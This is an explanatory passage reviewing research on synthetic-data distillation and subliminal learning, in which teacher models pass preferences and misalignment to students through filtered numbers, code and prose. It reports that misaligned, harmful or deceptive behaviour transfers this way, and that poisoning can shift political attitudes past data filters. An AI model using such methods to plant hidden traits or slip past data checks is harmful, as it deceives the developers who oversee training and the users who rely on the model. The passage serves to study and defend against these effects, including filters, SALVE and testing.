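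A filter can remove variety far faster than sampling error does. Losing variety is fine for a sum, which has one right answer, but it is a problem for tasks with many good answers, or if the verifier accepts only one of several valid methods. ReST-EM limits the damage by starting each round from the base model, keeping at most 10 solutions per problem and using an answer check that doesn't favour one method.

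### What a separate generator changes

A second copy of a model adds no knowledge. If both copies always choose their most likely answer, they agree on every question, so their agreement doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones. SOAR's teacher and student are also copies of one model, but SOAR's reward depends on the answers to real problems, which provide outside information. That information could explain SOAR's gains even if the teacher knows nothing the student doesn't.

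A generator or judge that was trained differently can add what it learned from that training. Suppose two models are each right 60% of the time, make independent errors, and spread those errors evenly over ten wrong answers. They are both right 36% of the time and give the same wrong answer 1.6% of the time, so an answer they agree on is right 96% of the time. Real models share much of their training text and many of their mistakes, so the benefit would be smaller. Song and colleagues found that for a fixed generator, the gap grew with larger judges. For a fixed judge, the gap shrank as the generator improved, because a better model's mistakes are harder to spot.

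Freezing the generator adds no knowledge either, but it stops errors from feeding back into the data. In the normal example, if every round draws its 100 samples from the original distribution, the expected variance is 99% of the original in every round, and the loss never compounds. Shafayat and colleagues' fixed votes work the same way. A model that starts giving one answer to everything no longer earns a reward for it, because the votes came from the original model. But the original model's mistakes stay in the labels, however much the learner improves.

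Freezing the teacher therefore trades progress for stability. Shenfeld and colleagues' frozen teacher was stable but produced a weaker student than a teacher that slowly followed the student's improvement. In Han and colleagues' work on chest X-rays, an improving teacher also gave better results overall than a frozen one, although with the 4-billion-weight models the frozen teacher did best on one of six benchmarks. That comparison uses the best of three versions of the student, which favours the improving teacher. Their teacher also had the correct answer and the radiology report in its prompt, which gave it outside information to keep it from drifting as it changed.

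## Unintended traits that pass from generator to learner

Freezing a teacher stops its errors from building up over repeated rounds, but the student can still pick up traits that nobody meant to teach. In subliminal learning, these traits pass through data that contains no reference to them. Alex Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025, and *Nature* published their paper in April 2026.

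### The number experiment

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the standard procedure:

1. The teacher gets a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, which tells it that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. It then continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. A program discards every answer that is badly formatted or contains anything except numbers and separators.
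3. A fresh copy of the same model, without the instruction about cats, is the student. It trains on about 10,000 of the remaining answers.
4. The researchers ask the student 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?", many times each.

In Cloud and colleagues' best-known example, GPT-4.1 nano chose the owl in 12% of its answers before training on numbers generated by a teacher that preferred owls, and in more than 60% afterwards. Control students train on numbers from a teacher without the preference, because training on any list of numbers might change how a model talks about animals. The effect also occurs in open-weight models. Nief and colleagues raised the rate at which Qwen2.5-7B named the wolf from 8.9% to 50.4%, but found no effect for the dolphin.

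Harmful behaviour can pass in the same way. Cloud and colleagues trained students on numbers, code and written reasoning from misaligned teachers (models that give harmful or deceptive answers), and the students became misaligned too. According to a Japanese press summary from Nature Asia, this happened even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

### Why a shared starting point matters

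Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about students that start from the same weights as their teacher. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, restate its core in a few lines. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting weights and $\Delta$ the change that gave the teacher its trait. Let $J$ be the table of how much each output on the training prompts changes when each weight changes. For a small $\Delta$, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. One gradient step towards those outputs moves the student by

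$$\delta \propto J^{\top} J \Delta$$

To see whether this moves the student in the teacher's direction, multiply the two changes together:

$$\Delta^{\top}\delta \;\propto\; \Delta^{\top} J^{\top} J \Delta = \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the step never points away from the teacher's change. If the teacher acquired its trait through one small gradient step on some loss, $\Delta$ points in a direction that lowers that loss. The student's step therefore also lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged, whatever prompts the student trained on.

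In an invented example, a model has two weights, $a$ and $b$. Its output on number prompts is $a+b$, and its preference for owls is $a+2b$. One training step on owls moves the teacher's weights by (0.1, 0.2), which raises its number output by 0.3 and its owl preference by 0.5. The student trains only to close the 0.3 gap in number output. With a learning rate of 0.1, its weights move by (0.03, 0.03), which raises its owl preference by 0.09 even though it was never trained on owls.

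Now suppose a student from another family has the same gap to close, but its fondness for owls is $a-2b$. The same step would lower its fondness by 0.03. The proof requires both models to have the same $J$ and the same trait loss, which isn't guaranteed when they have different starting points.

The theorem gives only the sign of the effect, so the effect could be tiny, or zero if the teacher's change doesn't alter its outputs on the training prompts. It covers one small step, while real training takes thousands. It also shows only that a shared initialization is enough to move the student toward the teacher, not that a different initialization would prevent this.

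### Many steps instead of one

*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tests whether training continues to push a student toward its teacher's traits over many steps. The experiment used a small classifier of handwritten digits, with ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to classify digits. The student started from the same weights and learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. Over 100 repetitions, the students classified 55% of real digits correctly on average, compared with about 10% for guessing.

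At each step, Kitkana and Arora compared the student's gradient with the gradient that would improve its digit recognition. The two gradients pointed slightly the same way in 78% of steps, but their average cosine similarity was only 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. When they removed this small shared part from each update, accuracy fell to 10%.

Removing it had no visible effect on how well the student matched the three extra outputs. As with teacher hacking, the problem didn't show up in the measure used in training. Developers can use this defence only if they know about the unwanted trait, because they have to compute a gradient for it. A simpler precaution, penalising the student for moving away from its starting outputs early in training, reduced accuracy only to 49%.

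How far the teacher moves from the starting point also matters. In a similar experiment, Zhang and Chen found that students did better as this distance grew, up to a point, and then did worse. Beyond some distance, many different weight changes would produce the same outputs, so matching the outputs no longer leads the student towards the teacher.

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* that a shared start is strictly necessary in this digit experiment. That is plausible for outputs whose only meaning comes from the network's random initial weights. But unrelated language models learn from similar human text, so they could form some similar associations between words and numbers.

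### Teachers and students of different origin

Tang and colleagues' October 2026 experiments found some transfer even between models of different origin. The table shows how often this happened and how large the effect could get when students trained on number sequences.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among these | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points | 98.9 points |
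| Pythia, different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points | 61.1 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points | 44.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points | 50.2 points |
| OLMo, different initial weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, in either direction | 14% | 2.5 points | 18.9 points |

The test in the first column is demanding because a student passes only if it gives the teacher's animal a higher probability than every control did. Each gain is measured against the student's own matched control, and the median includes only students that passed. So about 90% of the Pythia students whose teacher had different initial weights and data order either failed the test or gained at most 0.8 points. The higher median for pairs that mix Pythia and OLMo doesn't mean that transfer was stronger there, because fewer of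 those students passed and the control probability they had to beat may have been different.

A share of 19%, or 5,010 students, is still far more than chance would produce. When Tang and colleagues shuffled the labels at random, the count stayed below about 590 in 95% of shuffles. For the mixed pairs, the actual count was 774, and 95% of shuffles stayed below about 230. The transfer is real but usually tiny, with a few large exceptions. Many of the strongest cases in Pythia came after long training that also damaged the student's general command of language, though the OLMo students showed hardly any such damage.

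Earlier experiments could easily have missed effects this small. Tang and colleagues trained thousands of students across many settings and directly measured the probability of the animal's name. Researchers who train only a handful of students and count the animals named in sampled answers would have trouble telling a gain of one point from variation between training runs.

Swapping teacher and student could also change the amount of transfer a lot, even between models of the same size and design. When Tang and colleagues repeated the experiment with copies saved during the models' initial training, some were better at passing on a preference than at acquiring one. A developer who finds little transfer between two copies of a model therefore can't assume that the data it generates are safe for other models.

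### Transfer when the student writes the text

Tang and colleagues also tested on-policy distillation, in which the student sees no text written by the teacher. They had students continue ordinary documents and removed any text that mentioned the teacher's preferred animal. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including pairs of Pythia and OLMo models and pairs of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models. In 13 of the 30 pairs, the teacher passed on more of the preference than a teacher made from the student's own base model did.

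The trait passes to the student partly in an ordinary way, through the probabilities the teacher gives to possible next words. If a student writes "In the forest we saw a", a teacher with a preference for bears may give "bear" a higher probability than an ordinary model would. The student learns from that probability even if it then writes "deer". Words related to the preferred animal were among the teacher's ten most likely next tokens more than a hundred times as often as among the untrained model's.

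Tang and colleagues then limited the loss to the teacher's ten most likely tokens and excluded animal names, which drastically reduced the transfer. Some transfer remained between copies of the same model, but almost none remained from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one. So some of the cross-model transfer in this setting isn't very subliminal, because the training signal includes the animal's name even though the text doesn't.

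Misalignment also passes from teacher to student this way. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) made teachers by fine-tuning models on one narrow kind of harmful answer, such as bad medical advice. This tends to make a model misaligned on unrelated questions too, which is called emergent misalignment. The students started from the same well-behaved model and trained only on harmless prompts.

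On-policy distillation passed on more misalignment than fine-tuning on the teacher's text, and about as much as training on the teacher's full probabilities for that text. Changing the prompts, or using responses from another model, changed how much misalignment the student picked up. The teacher determined where it appeared, usually most strongly in the kind of task where the teacher had learned to misbehave. A shared task, such as giving advice, mattered more than a shared subject, such as medicine. Because these teachers and students share an origin, the experiment doesn't show whether misalignment would pass as easily between model families.

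### Transfer through ordinary prose

A trait can pass through prose in more ways than it can through numbers. Tang and colleagues cite two 2026 papers, by Draganov and colleagues and by Aden-Ali and colleagues, in which preferences passed between model families through filtered natural-language text. Draganov and colleagues also changed student models' attitudes towards political figures, and they write in their paper's title that such poisoning "can survive data-level defences".

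Aden-Ali and colleagues gave a teacher model a trait-inducing prompt and used it to score existing preference data rather than write new examples. They then kept the examples that agreed most with the prompt. Training on those examples had a similar effect. A developer who uses a model only to choose training examples could therefore also pass on the model's traits.

Tang and colleagues point out that prose can carry a wider range of meaning than numbers. An enthusiastic tone or a habit of choosing certain topics could suggest a preference without naming it, and any competent reader might pick that up. If so, transfer through prose is partly ordinary learning from clues the filter missed, and a shared origin between teacher and student would matter much less.

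### What carries a preference in a list of numbers

One possible carrier of the trait is how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues recorded the first number in each of a biased teacher's 10,000 answers. They then replaced every number in an unbiased model's answers with a random draw from that record, so neither the order of the numbers nor their relation to the prompt could carry information about the trait. This preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models.

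Cloud and colleagues, and later Schrodi and colleagues, had concluded that transfer depends on the order of the teacher's numbers. When they shuffled the numbers across the teacher's answers, which keeps the frequencies but destroys the order, transfer fell sharply in GPT-4.1 nano, Qwen and Gemma. Those models were larger and instruction-tuned, whereas Tang and colleagues, who reached the opposite conclusion, used small base models. The difference between Pythia and OLMo suggests that the role of order varies by model.

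Schrodi and colleagues traced the signal to what they call divergence tokens, the few positions at which teachers with different preferences would choose different next tokens. For example, a cat-loving teacher and a dog-loving one might continue a list identically for nine numbers and differ on the tenth, so only the tenth could show which teacher wrote the list. When the researchers excluded such tokens from training, the effect disappeared. Zur and colleagues had earlier proposed that raising the probability of certain numbers also raises that of a particular animal's name. This can't fully explain the effect, since Schrodi and colleagues still found transfer without those numbers.

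*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examines how the student absorbs the signal in the teacher's data. A system prompt such as "You love cats" shifts the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes at each token, by roughly the same amount and in the same direction each time. Adding this fixed shift, called a steering vector, to the activations has much the same effect as the prompt. Students trained on the teacher's number sequences developed a similar vector. Cancelling that vector in the student removed more than half of the acquired preference, and cancelling the teacher's vector while the teacher wrote the data prevented nearly all of the transfer.

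This account also fits the weak transfer between model families. Qwen and OLMo represent "cat" differently, so a vector that helps Qwen predict a cat-loving Qwen's numbers may have no counterpart in OLMo. When Blank and colleagues steered OLMo with its own vectors, it became worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

Steering also predicted which animal preferences would transfer. Students acquired no preference for the four animals whose vectors never changed the model's output. Tang and colleagues found a similar association in Pythia, but could no longer detect it after controlling for the strength of the teacher's preference, which is easier to measure.

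### Is it an artefact of low-rank training?

Most of these experiments use LoRA. Nief and colleagues varied its rank, which limits how complex the change to the weights can be. Transfer was strongest at middle ranks, weak at low and high ranks, and absent when they trained all the weights. They conclude that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA. Blank and colleagues also found subliminal learning only with low-rank training, and argue that it needs an adaptive optimiser such as Adam rather than plain stochastic gradient descent.

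Tang and colleagues got transfer in a Pythia model without LoRA, by training all the weights with plain gradient descent at a much higher learning rate. Their experiment differed from Nief and colleagues' in several other ways that could explain the different results. Nief and colleagues used models with 4 to 7 billion weights, gave the teacher its preference through a prompt and counted animals in sampled answers. Tang and colleagues used a model with 160 million weights, gave the teacher its preference through fine-tuning and measured probabilities. LoRA therefore isn't necessary for the effect, but the details of training can determine whether it is large enough to notice.

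Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, provide more evidence that data can carry a signal that the usual training doesn't pick up. Some models show no subliminal learning under the usual procedure, but some of these models acquired the trait when the researchers trained only the table that turns tokens into vectors, or added meaningless tokens to the student's system prompt.

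### What a student may fail to inherit

A student can learn a teacher's trait only if the trait affects the outputs that the student copies. A trait that barely affects them may not transfer, even if the student and teacher start from the same model. Zhang and Chen trained classifiers on both digits and pictures of clothing, then trained the teacher to confuse trousers with sandals. The student started from the earlier, correct model and learned to match only the teacher's outputs for digits. A narrow network passed on about 41% of the confusion, while two convolutional networks, a common design for images, passed on almost none.

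The same limit can be useful in unlearning, which is training meant to remove an ability from a finished model, such as knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. Unlearning often only suppresses the ability, and a little fine-tuning brings it back. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee, Foote and colleagues showed that this happens even when the model is trained to imitate one that never had the ability. They then trained students with random initial weights on the outputs of an unlearned model. These students acquired its visible behaviour but not the suppressed ability, and teaching them that ability took much more training than restoring it in the unlearned model.

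Training a student from random weights takes a lot of computation, so the researchers also tried starting from a copy of the unlearned model with noise added to its weights. More noise makes the removal more durable but requires more distillation to repair the model's other abilities. On small language and arithmetic tasks, the strongest setting made the removal as durable as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data, while using 60% to 80% as much computation.

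These results are compatible with subliminal learning. A teacher's preference for owls slightly changes the numbers it generates, so a student can learn the preference from them. A fully suppressed ability should leave hardly any trace in the teacher's outputs, and a student with new weights, unlike a copy of the original model, doesn't already contain it. However, Tang and colleagues' results show that new weights don't block every trace, so a developer should still try to restore the ability in the student before concluding that it is gone.

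### What filters, other families and tests can catch

Filters can catch explicit mentions of a trait, which are worth removing because they teach it far more directly than subtle patterns do. But filters can't be expected to catch a small change in how often a number appears, just as reading Thrush and colleagues' paraphrases wouldn't reveal the picture that training on them produces in a student's weights. In on-policy distillation, the teacher's influence isn't in the text at all, so an equivalent filter would have to remove tokens from the loss, and the developer would need to know which ones.

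Altering the data can do more to stop traits from passing to the student than searching it. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* cites experiments in which shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroyed the signal. It attributes this to the way deep random networks scramble their inputs. But in Pythia, much of the signal survived even when the data had no order, and paraphrasing may not remove a clue in the text's meaning.

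A cleverer check is to search for the system prompt that best explains the data. On average, no prompt can predict a teacher's text better than the one the teacher had, because that prompt brings the KL divergence to zero. Hu, Koyejo and Potts developed a method called SALVE that optimises a list of vectors in place of the system prompt, then has the model put them into words and keeps the wording that best predicts the data. One recovered prompt described an assistant with "a profound love for cats". SALVE named the teacher's favourite animal in 18 of 20 runs, while seven standard methods never did.

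SALVE sometimes flagged a trait that the student had not acquired, so a positive result is a reason to test the student, not proof of harm. It was less reliable when the teacher's trait came from a steering vector instead of a prompt. Its search also uses the model that produced the data, which a developer who buys or downloads a dataset may not have.

A teacher from a different model family than the student should prevent most transfer of traits through numbers or other text with little meaning, but a second copy of the student's model offers no such protection. A different family helps much less in on-policy distillation or when the training text is prose, and it doesn't prevent the student from learning harmful behaviour that the text openly demonstrates.

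Testing the student can reveal a trait regardless of how it was passed on, but only if the tests cover that trait. In Zhao and Zhong's *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a teacher that preferred emerald could increase a student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald. In 75% of 900 combinations of trait and training condition, another trait increased more than the teacher's own. A developer who knows about a teacher's trait should therefore test the student for related traits too.

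How often a trait appears also depends on the wording around the question. Nief and colleagues' student named the wolf in 50.4% of answers when tested with the system prompt from its training, and in 12.9% with no system prompt. They traced much of the effect to the word "Qwen" in that prompt. A test in one setting can miss a trait that appears in another, so tests should include both the prompts used in training and those that users will see.

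Testing the teacher is easier but less informative. Tang and colleagues trained some teachers on documents written in the first person, and these teachers preferred bears more strongly but passed on less of the preference. Tests for misalignment should at least cover the tasks on which the teacher might have learned bad behaviour. A problem found in time may be fairly easy to correct. Askin and colleagues restored good behaviour with well-behaved examples from almost any subject and task, or with a well-behaved teacher.
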